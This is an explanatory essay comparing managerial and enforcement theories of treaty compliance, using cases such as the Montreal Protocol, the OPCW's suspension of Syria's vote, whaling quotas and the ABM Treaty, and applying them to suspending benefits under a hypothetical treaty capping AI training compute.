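# Managerial and enforcement theories of treaty compliance, and what they imply for suspending treaty benefits

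## Treaty compliance and the suspension of benefits

When a state breaks a treaty, the other members have to decide how to respond. Most large treaties have a body for this, usually a conference of all the members with a smaller council or committee under it. That body has two broad options. It can help the state comply by providing money, training or a clearer statement of the rules, or it can suspend some of the state's membership benefits until the breach ends. Scholars of international law and politics have argued since at least the early 1990s about which response works better, and much of their disagreement is about why states break treaties.

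Two recent cases lie near opposite ends of the range. In 2025 Israel reported itself to the committee that handles breaches of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. Israel had exceeded its 2024 limit for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. The limit was 1.6 tons, weighted by how much each gas damages the ozone layer. According to the UN Environment Programme's *List of implementation committee recommendations*, Israel told the committee that it was working on a plan to return to compliance but could not finish it before the meeting.

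Syria's case was different. In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning such weapons, suspended Syria's right to vote. Their decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (OPCW, 2021), cites investigators who found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017. Few people would want a treaty body to treat these two governments alike, but most breaches are harder to interpret than either of these.

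### Duty, breach and compliance

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty, in essence, as a written agreement between states under international law. It requires each party to perform a treaty in good faith once the treaty is in force. A party may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform, so a government is still in breach if its parliament refuses to pass a statute that the treaty requires.

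The legal definition of a breach does not depend on motive. Under Article 12 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the standard statement of the general rules, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance "materially impossible". A short-staffed ministry makes performance difficult but not impossible, and the excuse also fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation. Under Article 29, a state that has breached an obligation must still perform it.

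The law treats both a government that cheats and a government that tries but falls short as being in breach, and the difference between them matters only when someone has to choose a response. A breach is wilful if the government could have complied but chose not to. Whether it could have complied depends on its capacity, meaning the money, staff, technical skill and legal authority it needs to do what it promised.

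Compliance is conduct that matches what a treaty requires. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, separates primary obligations, such as never using chemical weapons, from secondary ones, such as sending the OPCW required information by a deadline. Missing that deadline and using sarin both breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a simple count of breaches would give them equal weight.

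### Why compliance is not effectiveness

Effectiveness is whether a treaty solves the problem that led states to make it. Whaling is the usual illustration of the gap between compliance and effectiveness. Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946, and the commission they created set an Antarctic catch limit of 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit meant one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, in proportion to the oil each yields. Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, describes the figure as little better than a guess by three scientists, one of whom recalled that 16,000 looked more reliable than 15,000 or 20,000. Most of the commission's scientific advisers came to think the limit was too high, but they had difficulty saying by how much, and the commission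 at first left it unchanged. By 1965 the catch had fallen to 4,500 units. The commission had cut the quotas sharply by then, but the fleets could not find enough whales to fill even the lower quotas.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in a footnote to *On Compliance* that the parties had fully obeyed the whaling quotas, and that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Soviet whaling records that came to light after the Cold War show that the collapse of humpback populations was in large part a well-hidden failure of compliance. Ivashchenko and Clapham use these records in *Too Much Is Never Enough* to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the International Whaling Commission. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. Those catches set off a population crash that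 closed the shore whaling stations of Australia and New Zealand.

The example still holds, but in a weaker form. Ivashchenko and Clapham also find that the legal limits were too high and that many populations were already declining under them, so a fleet that obeyed every rule would still have reduced the stock. Andresen suspects that by the early 1960s the whales might have been no worse off without any regulation.

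The honest fleets could easily keep to the quotas because, as Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch for most of the treaty's history, so complying required little change. States can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, and those states came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without doing anything about them.

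A rule can also change behaviour when many people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles broke the US federal limit on ozone smog on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s and, by an official estimate, on fewer than 60 in 1999, so its air improved even though the city was out of compliance throughout. Raustiala prefers to judge effectiveness by whether a rule changes behaviour in the desired direction, because too many other things affect whether a problem gets solved.

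A treaty body can raise its compliance rate by loosening the rules, so a high rate alone is poor evidence that its way of handling breaches works, whether or not it imposes penalties.

### What a treaty body can suspend

Benefit suspension is the temporary withdrawal of advantages of treaty membership in response to a breach. These advantages fall into three kinds, and the effect of losing them varies considerably by kind.

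**Participation rights** are rights to take part in running the treaty. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and the sites behind them, declare any other weapons it still held, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. When Syria did none of this, the full conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office. The conference promised to restore all three once the OPCW's Director-General reported that Syria had taken the required steps. The suspension did not change Syria's duties or affect its ability to declare a stockpile or admit an inspector.

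Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the loss of those rights "largely symbolic", though it did send a political signal. Members restored the vote in July 2026, five years after suspending it, and DW reports that they cited a "significant change in circumstances" since the fall of the Assad government. The restoration followed a change of government, so it offers little evidence that losing the vote had influenced the old government.

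**Reward benefits** are advantages that a state values but does not need in order to comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, also promises its members cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Dunworth treats that promise, and similar clauses in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, as inducements to join rather than as ways to help states comply. A government that loses a reactor project loses electricity and some prestige, but it can still refrain from building a bomb.

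**Compliance assistance** is money, training or equipment that helps a state meet its treaty duties. It may pay for training officials, drafting a domestic law or destroying old weapons. Dunworth argues that treaties have come to rely on it partly because their obligations have grown more detailed and more expensive to carry out. The other reason is that most members of the weapons treaties never had the weapons and pose little risk, so assistance helps them put proper domestic controls in place without overburdening them.

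Treaty bodies can suspend this third kind as well. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures* lists three responses to a breach of the Montreal Protocol. The first is assistance, including technology transfer, finance and training. The second is issuing cautions, and the third is suspending specific rights and privileges, including those concerned with "transfer of technology" and the "financial mechanism". The parties can therefore respond to a breach by providing this help or by withdrawing it. In the decision commissioning the list, published by UNEP, the parties asked its drafters to bear in mind the need to provide "all assistance possible", particularly to developing countries.

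Suspending some benefits makes it harder for a state to comply. A state can still do everything the treaty requires after losing its vote or a reactor, but if it loses the money and technicians it was using to dismantle a stockpile, it has the same duty and less means of meeting it. If the government was cheating, the loss gives it a reason to stop but leaves it less able to comply if it later decides to. If the government was already trying to comply and failing, it has no decision to reverse, and the shortfall will probably grow.

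Suspending benefits can also discourage parties from reporting their noncompliance honestly. According to UNEP, the Montreal Protocol's procedure invites a party to come forward when it cannot comply fully despite its "best, bona fide efforts". A party that expected to lose its funding by doing so would have good reason to keep quiet. Such concerns have shaped treaty design. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that the newer environmental procedures are legitimate because they work by facilitating compliance and exclude far-reaching suspension of a party's rights.

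The line between a reward and assistance is not always clear. A shipment of laboratory equipment is assistance if a customs service needs it to identify banned refrigerants, and a reward if it goes to a university that would merely like to have it. A treaty body has to sort benefits by what a particular state needs to fulfill its duties, and cannot rely on the headings in the treaty text to do so.

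### Two accounts of why states breach

Managerial theorists attribute most treaty breaches to ambiguity, incapacity or delay rather than to a decision to cheat. They therefore favour clarification, assistance and transparency as remedies, and give a small role to sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Chayes and Chayes, the theory's best-known proponents, assume that states have a general propensity to comply. They argue that governments consent only to treaties that suit their interests to some degree, and that officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine because reconsidering compliance every time would take too much effort. They present this propensity as a working assumption, and think no statistics could prove either it or the opposite assumption, that states keep their word only when doing so serves their interests. They would not require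 strict compliance from a treaty's members, only an overall level that is acceptable given what the treaty is meant to protect.

According to enforcement theory, the further a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it (its "depth of cooperation"), the more each state stands to gain by cheating while the others carry the burden. Compliance with a demanding treaty therefore depends on penalties that outweigh the gain. Dunworth describes a closely related view, the "rational actor model", which holds that if states comply only when it directly serves their interests, sanctions and strong enforcement powers are essential. She places the available measures on a scale from soft to hard, with technical and legal assistance at the soft end and the suspension of privileges towards the hard end. Withdrawing assistance fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a hard measure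 that consists of removing a soft one.

### Limits on AI

Any treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same choice. "AI limits" here means proposed international rules that would cap or ban some AI development, such as training any model above a set amount of computation. No binding treaty of this kind exists yet, so every claim about how states would break one is a prediction.

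Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and developers can estimate it before they start, which makes it a convenient quantity to cap.

AI chips are processors that perform many of these operations in parallel. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup>. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice. Training on that scale therefore happens in large data centres full of chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count.

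A cap above anything developers planned to train would have perfect compliance and achieve nothing, like a generous whaling quota. A cap low enough to constrain them would be harder to keep. Some governments might want the advantage of a forbidden model. Others might be unable to find out what was running on their own territory because they lacked the engineers or the legal power to enter a private data centre.

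Whether such a treaty should cut benefits to a member that breaks it depends on three questions. The first is why states breach treaties, and how well the record supports the managerial and enforcement theories. The second is what would cause breaches of AI limits, where the gains from cheating and the technical demands of compliance could both be large. The third is whether cutting off assistance that a state needs in order to comply defeats the purpose of cutting it.

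## The managerial account: why states fail to comply without meaning to

Chayes and Chayes had both served in the US government before they studied treaty compliance. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, had been legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes had been undersecretary of the Air Force. They wanted to know how negotiators and treaty bodies could get more states to keep their promises, and this practical aim shaped their working assumption that states tend to comply.

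International lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had offered evidence for it, and they doubted that anyone could fairly count how often states comply. Iraq, for example, had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, but it had also invaded Iran and Kuwait. Realists, who explain state behavior by power and interest, hold that states keep treaties only when doing so benefits them. That claim is no easier to test, because once realists count a state's reputation among its interests, they can explain almost any act of compliance after the fact.

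Chayes and Chayes assume that governments will generally comply with treaties. Nobody can prove this or the rival assumption that governments are always calculating whether to comply, so they choose the one they find more useful. People who assume constant calculation look for ways to penalize breach, mostly through sanctions. Expecting compliance leads Chayes and Chayes to ask instead what went wrong when a government did not comply.

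The managerial account also needs the narrower claim that few breaches are wilful, which this reasoning does not cover. Researchers can test that claim against particular breaches. The article offers little support for it, only an appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and a footnote to a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He reviewed two hundred years of US foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. That count is small, but it covers a single powerful country and leaves out any breach that Keohane did not find interesting.

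### Why governments would comply by default

Chayes and Chayes give three reasons for their assumption: efficiency, interests and norms. The efficiency argument is that governments seldom use staff and time to reopen a settled question unless circumstances change. Officials who dislike the treaty can still resist it, but they usually do so by arguing about what the text means, because persuading colleagues to break it outright is much harder.

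The argument from interests is that states tend to comply with treaties because the process of making them takes their interests into account. Before the 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the American position and nine other departments and offices approved it, including the Department of Energy, NASA and the White House budget office, so agencies with a stake in the result could object early. Governments then negotiate with each other, which took more than ten years for the Law of the Sea. If breaches are still widespread, Chayes and Chayes conclude, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of the states living under it. They also grant that negotiators may settle for looser terms when they doubt that members could keep strict ones. This exposes their argument to the objection that states comply so often because they mostly promise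 what they would have done anyway.

As for norms, they argue that governments feel bound by treaties. Their example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile-defence system would have led the Americans to build something in response. With it, the same system would have caused outrage and endangered all cooperation between the two countries for a long time. The example shows that a promise changes how other states react to an act, but not that a sense of obligation restrains a government more than fear of that reaction does. An enforcement theorist could count the lost cooperation as a penalty. The care that governments take over treaty wording is better evidence, since they would have little reason to take it if nobody expected the words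 to bind.

### Ambiguity and delay as defences

If most breaches are not deliberate, they must have other causes, and Chayes and Chayes name three: ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. As lawyers, they find it helpful to think of these as defences, or grounds on which a state can excuse or justify an apparent breach. The state must plead its defence in good faith, and the other members can reject it. If they accept it, the conduct is, strictly speaking, not a violation.

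This view is more lenient than the general law of state responsibility, under which a state that fails to comply only because it lacks staff or money is still in breach. The difference matters less in practice because courts seldom hear these disputes. Other governments handle them in committees and through diplomatic channels, and they can accept an excuse that a judge would refuse.

Treaties are ambiguous because negotiators cannot foresee every case and sometimes cover a disagreement with words that each side can read in its own way. Some treaties are much more detailed than others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ran to two or three pages, while START, a later treaty on cutting long-range nuclear weapons, was the size of a telephone book. But adding detail does not cure ambiguity, because precise rules create loopholes, as tax codes do. World trade rules prohibited import quotas,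 so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese steel, US trade lawyers invented an arrangement under which the Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their own sales. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules.

A government can also follow its own reading of a treaty conscientiously and still do something its treaty partner would object to. The Reagan administration wanted a missile defence in space, but Congress insisted that testing stay within the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which ruled out tests of "components". Lawyers in a special Defense Department unit vetted every planned test under their own detailed rules. They concluded that the devices being tested could not work as components, usually because their power was too low or their design limited them in some other way. Outsiders could not always see those limits, and the rules were classified.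 Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

Managerial theorists defend delay on the ground that a state may need years to do what it has promised. START gave the two sides seven years to make their cuts, in three phases. The ozone treaties tightened in steps. The 1985 convention required no cuts, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the members agreed to end that use by the same date. Judging a state partway through such a process can make it look worse than it is.

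Delay is also an easy defence to abuse, because a government that never intends to comply can appear merely slow for years. Chayes and Chayes accept that some states joined human rights treaties without intending to comply. Interim deadlines like START's reduce the problem because the other parties can check progress before the final date.

### Duties to abstain and duties to regulate

Whether a state can plead incapacity depends on what the treaty requires. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Only states conduct such tests, so a government can comply by controlling its own conduct. Chayes and Chayes point out that every state can do this, however limited its resources.

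A 1985 protocol on air pollution required its members to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 per cent. The gas comes largely from private activity, such as generating power and driving cars. To comply, a government has to pass a law or decree, write detailed regulations, and get many companies and drivers to change what they do. That takes scientific judgement, competent officials and money. Even rich states fail at this kind of task. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries with as much will and ability to control such exports as any.

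A state may lack the capacity to meet even treaty duties that require action only by the state itself. START required the Soviet Union to destroy certain nuclear weapons, which it could presumably have done in the 1980s. When the Soviet Union broke up, Chayes and Chayes warned that many of the new states might lack the technical knowledge or materials to destroy them. Even reporting can be too much for a small ministry, as many developing countries found when the Montreal Protocol required data on their chemical use.

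The distinction affects how the other members should interpret a breach. A state that explodes a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere cannot plead incapacity, and it would struggle to plead ambiguity. A state whose sulphur emissions stay too high may not care, or it may be trying hard with too few inspectors, and the other members cannot tell which from the emissions figures alone. Chayes and Chayes suggest looking at the legal and administrative steps the government has taken, and perhaps holding it to account for any it has not. This check is sensible because a government has more control over its own regulations than over every chimney in the country, but it is incomplete because a government can pass a law it does not intend to enforce.

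Whether a treaty requires action or restraint also determines when cutting off assistance harms compliance. A state may well need foreign money to build up a pollution inspectorate, but it needs none to refrain from testing a bomb.

### The acceptable level of compliance

An economist would set the acceptable level of compliance at the point where further enforcement would cost more than the extra compliance is worth. Chayes and Chayes reply that nobody can put figures on either the cost or the benefit. Treaty members instead settle the level politically, and the same interests that fought over the treaty's terms fight over how strictly to apply them.

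The acceptable level of compliance tends to rise with the stakes. In the 1970s American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from building plants to reprocess spent nuclear fuel, which can yield material for bombs. Yet even in arms control, states tolerate considerable noncompliance. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations without seriously moving to leave the treaties, because the violations did not threaten the basic bargain.

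Chayes and Chayes also think scholars exaggerate how quickly a treaty collapses when some members cheat, since states that still benefit on balance will keep complying. But they do expect a tipping point, and suggest that the ivory trade may have been close to one in 1989. The members of the endangered species convention had voted to ban the trade, but the convention allowed any state to opt out. If Japan, a major importer, had done so, little would have remained of the ban. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and other members indicated that they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its environment agency said that it wanted to avoid isolation. Opting out would have been legal, so the pressure was aimed more at saving the treaty than at punishing a breach.

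If "acceptable" compliance means whatever level the members will accept, compliance can be acceptable even when the treaty fails to solve its problem. The standard helps explain why members tolerate some breaches and resist others, but they cannot use it to judge whether they are tolerating too much.

### Demands for justification and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The remedies follow from the causes. Better procedures for settling disputes help resolve ambiguity, and technical and financial assistance helps states that lack the capacity to comply. Transparency makes national policies more likely to move towards the agreed standard over time. Chayes and Chayes treat all of these as parts of "jawboning", their word for the long effort to talk a state into changing its ways. The other members ask the state to explain suspect conduct, examine its reasons, and address the valid ones. They can clarify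 the rule if it was unclear, or provide money if the state lacked it. A state that was honestly failing should then improve, while one that was cheating runs out of excuses and has to choose between complying and openly defying the rule, which even powerful states find very uncomfortable.

Members can therefore also use assistance to test a government's intentions. A government that gets the equipment it asked for and still does not comply can no longer blame a lack of equipment. If members cut off assistance at the first sign of trouble, they won't find out whether the government would have used it to comply.

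The article's hard case is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because one deep inland could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia. The Soviet Union had earlier put other radars as far as 400 kilometres inside the border, which was arguably still the edge of so vast a country. The United States did not react to those earlier radars, and some observers thought this had encouraged the Soviet government to go further.

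Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The two governments argued about it for years, sometimes at the highest level, until the Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to eliminate the radar. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty, though late in the Reagan administration officials disagreed over whether to call the radar a "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend a treaty.

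For Chayes and Chayes, the episode shows how demands for justification can leave a deliberate violator without a credible defense. But the United States also linked progress on future arms agreements to a settlement, so the Soviet government stood to lose something it wanted. The admission came under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had many other reasons to seek better relations with Washington. One case is not enough to separate these influences. It does show that a government can apply pressure without suspending the benefits of the treaty in dispute, since the United States kept the ABM Treaty in force and held back new agreements instead.

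Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor, argued in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) that this account of persuasion covers the argument between governments about what a rule means, but too little of the crucial next stage, in which the rule becomes part of a state's own law. In Koh's view, repeated dealings between governments, courts and private groups produce an interpretation of the rule, which the state then absorbs through statutes, court rulings and official procedures. After that, an official who wants to break the treaty has to get past domestic law and the people who defend it.

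The American missile-defence tests fit Koh's view better than Krasnoyarsk does. Congress held the administration to the traditional reading of the treaty, and a Pentagon legal office applied that reading to each test. Koh's view also suggests that the timing of a suspension matters. Help with drafting a law can have lasting effects once the law is in force, but may have none if the help is suspended before the law passes.

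### Suspending and expelling members

The article grew into a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), which has a chapter on suspending and expelling members. The book groups these measures with military and economic sanctions and is pessimistic about sanctions in general. Treaties rarely authorise sanctions, members rarely use the authority they have, and the book considers sanctions "likely to be ineffective when used". They usually need a great power to take the lead, which seldom happens. Members therefore punish some offenders and overlook others, which damages the legitimacy of the whole system. The book also holds, in a passage quoted by Perez (1996) in *Who Killed Sovereignty*, that most noncompliance comes from a lack of "capability or clarity or priority", which makes coercive enforcement "as misguided as it is costly".

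Later data confirm that suspension is rare. Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) found that about a third of intergovernmental organisations have charters that allow it, but few suspensions occur. Most of those followed coups, undemocratic elections, human rights violations and similar political events, and had little to do with unpaid dues or other noncompliance. Russia's exclusion from international organisations, which *Outcasting the Aggressor* describes as "almost unprecedented in modern history", was a response to its invasion of Ukraine. Because suspension has rarely been used for the ordinary breaches that most treaty bodies deal with, the book's claim that it does not work is hard to confirm or refute for those breaches.

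Expulsion is a particular problem for anyone who relies on persuasion, because a government that no longer attends meetings no longer has to explain itself there. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey (2019) find no consensus on whether organisations should use expulsion, and one objection they report is that it cuts all ties with the state. Suspending a state's vote, as the OPCW did with Syria, still allows it to attend meetings.

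The book's pessimism about these measures is in some tension with its main thesis that sovereignty now consists in "membership in reasonably good standing" in the organisations and treaties through which states manage their common affairs. If governments value their standing that much, the threat of losing it should influence them, and Japan's decision on ivory suggests that it sometimes does. The two positions are compatible if threatening these measures is more useful than carrying them out, because an expelled state has less standing left to protect.

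Perez doubts that concern for good standing can settle conflicts over basic values. Some members of the whaling commission supported a ban so that stocks could recover enough to be hunted again, while others thought commercial whaling was morally wrong. More discussion would not have reconciled them. A state that keeps losing such an argument can leave, as Japan did in 2019, when it resumed commercial whaling.

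North Korea is a harder test. *The New Sovereignty* cites it as a state that could not fully resist international pressure even in its isolation. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept the required inspection agreement until 1992. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see suspect sites, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice hours before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal, the United States agreed to arrange new reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its existing ones. The most sensitive parts of the new reactors would arrive only after North Korea had accounted for its past nuclear activities. Perez sees both approaches in the deal, since it drew North Korea into cooperation but held back the most valuable benefit until it complied. The deal later broke down,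 and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

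## The enforcement account: why deeper agreements need penalties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the best-known reply to the managerial school in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept its main finding, that states usually keep their treaties and that penalties have had little to do with it. But they think this is little evidence about the stricter treaties that governments may want in future, because most existing treaties require states to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway.

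They explain the mistake with an invented story about school orchestras. A school board member suspects that music teachers exaggerate the harm done by budget cuts. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has kept up its funding. The players make few mistakes in either district, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the choice of music. An orchestra with little time to rehearse will avoid embarrassment by playing something easy, so the orchestras in her district may have been playing Haydn while those in the rival district played Mahler, which is harder.

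States choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating a rule that they expect many members to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states keep whatever promises they make, or that they promise only what they can easily keep, and one cannot tell which from the rate alone. This selection problem arises because the treaties that exist are not a fair sample of those that states could have made. Raustiala gives the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires many of its members only to continue not building nuclear weapons.

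### Estimating depth

Compliance with a treaty should be judged against how much the treaty requires, just as a musical performance should be judged against the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues use depth of cooperation for this, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Ideally they would measure the share of the possible benefits that a treaty achieves, but nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve.

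Since nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, they suggest two substitutes: conditions when the states signed, or a projection of the trend up to that time. The two can give very different results. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant and signs a treaty that limits it to 90 in ten years. Compared with emissions at signing, the treaty requires a cut of 10. If emissions had been growing by 5 units a year, the trend would have taken them to 150, so the treaty requires a cut of 60 from the projected level. If they had been falling by 2 a year, they would have reached 80 without any treaty, so the limit requires no additional cut.

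Downs and colleagues call both estimates crude. They also warn that cooperation on some problems offers little gain, so even a very good treaty would look shallow.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A government can want a treaty and still be tempted to break it. Two countries with high tariffs would both gain if both cut them, because their exporters would sell more. But each government also gains votes and donations by protecting its own industries, and it would most like to keep that protection while the other country opens its market. The invented numbers below show how much each government values the four possible outcomes.

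| | B keeps tariffs low | B raises tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps tariffs low** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A raises tariffs** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by raising its tariffs whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps its tariffs low, and 1 instead of 0 if B raises them. The same is true for B, so both raise their tariffs and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping them low. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who face the same kind of choice over whether to confess.

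The outcome can change if the two governments face the same choice every year, because each can respond to what the other did. In the best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, a state starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Suppose A cheats for a year and both countries then return to high tariffs for a while as punishment. A gains 2 in the year it cheats and loses 2 in each year of punishment.

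Governments usually care less about next year than about this one. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.95, a benefit next year is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit today. A then loses 1.9 in today's terms from one year of punishment, slightly less than the 2 it gained, so it still benefits from cheating. A second year of punishment raises the loss to about 3.7, which is more than A gained.

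In general, the discounted loss from punishment must exceed the gain from cheating:

*L* × (δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + … + δ<sup>*T*</sup>) > *G*

*G* is the gain from cheating for one period, *L* is the loss in each period of punishment, and *T* is the number of periods the punishment lasts. When δ is 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods and 19 for a punishment that never ends. Even endless punishment will therefore fail to deter cheating if the gain is more than 19 times the loss in each period.

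With some agreements, states may disagree about which rule to adopt, but none gains by departing from it once it is in place. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, mentions rules for transferring money between banks in different countries and for handling emergencies at sea. He does not claim to know how many treaties are of this kind, but he argues that agreements resembling a prisoner's dilemma need some form of enforcement, and usually more of it as they get deeper.

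### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues model two states that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent and cut them by equal amounts. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. This follows from their assumption that a government loses almost nothing by setting its tariff slightly below the level it would choose for itself, but loses more with each further cut than with the one before.

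With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment of at least two periods to make cheating unprofitable. Longer punishments can sustain deeper cuts, though each extra period adds less than the last. Even the harshest punishment, abandoning cooperation for good after a single breach, can sustain a cut of only 37.19 per cent. A slightly deeper cut would still leave both governments better off than no treaty, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

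The exact figure applies only to this model because different payoffs or a different discount factor would change it. The more general result, that deeper treaties need heavier penalties, holds as long as temptation grows faster than benefit. This assumption is plausible for trade, where each further cut exposes more firms to foreign competition.

In this model the penalty must at least equal what the cheater gained, whatever harm the cheating caused. Suppose a state saves $20 million by ignoring a pollution treaty and does $5 million of damage to its neighbour. Making it pay for the damage would leave it $15 million ahead. If it had saved only $2 million, a penalty slightly above that would deter it, however great the damage. Downs and colleagues accept that this may be unfair, but they put deterrence first.

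The penalty does not have to resemble the offence. Downs points out that members of a fishing treaty could respond to overfishing by charging a fine, withdrawing some of their diplomats, or halting talks on another subject, rather than by overfishing themselves. He also counts withholding a promised loan or technology transfer as a penalty, so penalties can include the loss of a treaty benefit.

The simple model leaves out mistakes about whether a state has cheated. In arms control and trade, a state may see a violation where there was none and retaliate, and the other side may then retaliate too. Downs thinks it is more efficient to demand stronger evidence before punishing, and then to punish more heavily. He admits this is hard for politicians, because their opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations while they wait for proof.

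### Shallow and deep arms treaties

If penalties hardly matter, many treaties should have required large changes from states without any means of enforcement. Downs and colleagues looked for such treaties among American arms agreements since 1945, and found that the main Cold War limits on nuclear weapons required little change. The interim agreement of 1972, for example, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. Both sides could still add missiles on submarines and improve the weapons they had.

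Its successor, SALT II, did require significant cuts in launchers and bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads rise by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles it allowed on bombers, each side's total nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. These limits closely matched what the two governments already planned to build.

Later agreements are harder for the enforcement account to explain. A 1987 treaty eliminated the two superpowers' intermediate-range missiles, a 1990 treaty greatly reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. None of them had an enforcement clause. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements with little enforcement "clearly do" exist, and are inclined to include these three treaties.

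They then suggest that the agreements may be less deep than they look. Estimates of depth compare the treaty with earlier Soviet behaviour, but the Soviet political system had disappeared by the time they wrote. They liken this to judging the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour after the Second World War with its behaviour during it.

This point is reasonable for START, which the two sides signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is weaker for the 1987 treaty, unless Gorbachev's government already counts as a different system. Arguing this way is also risky, because anyone who explains away every deep treaty that lacks penalties will never find evidence against the theory. A better answer may be that the treaties had an unwritten penalty, because each side knew the other could respond to cheating by building missiles again.

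### Trade rules from the GATT to the WTO

A better test is to follow one set of rules as it becomes stricter. If the enforcement account is right, penalties should get stronger as the rules get deeper. Downs and colleagues think trade is one of the best examples. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty, governments negotiated several rounds of tariff cuts. In 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it, with rules that also covered services and intellectual property.

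GATT members often broke the rules. The United States restricted imports of sugar, Japan did the same with beef and citrus fruit, and Canada limited exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Some of the rules were vague, but hardly anyone, including the governments responsible, blamed confusion for the European Community's subsidies on wheat flour and pasta. Downs and colleagues also don't think a lack of capacity had much to do with the violations. Domestic producers wanted protection, and governments gained politically by giving it to them.

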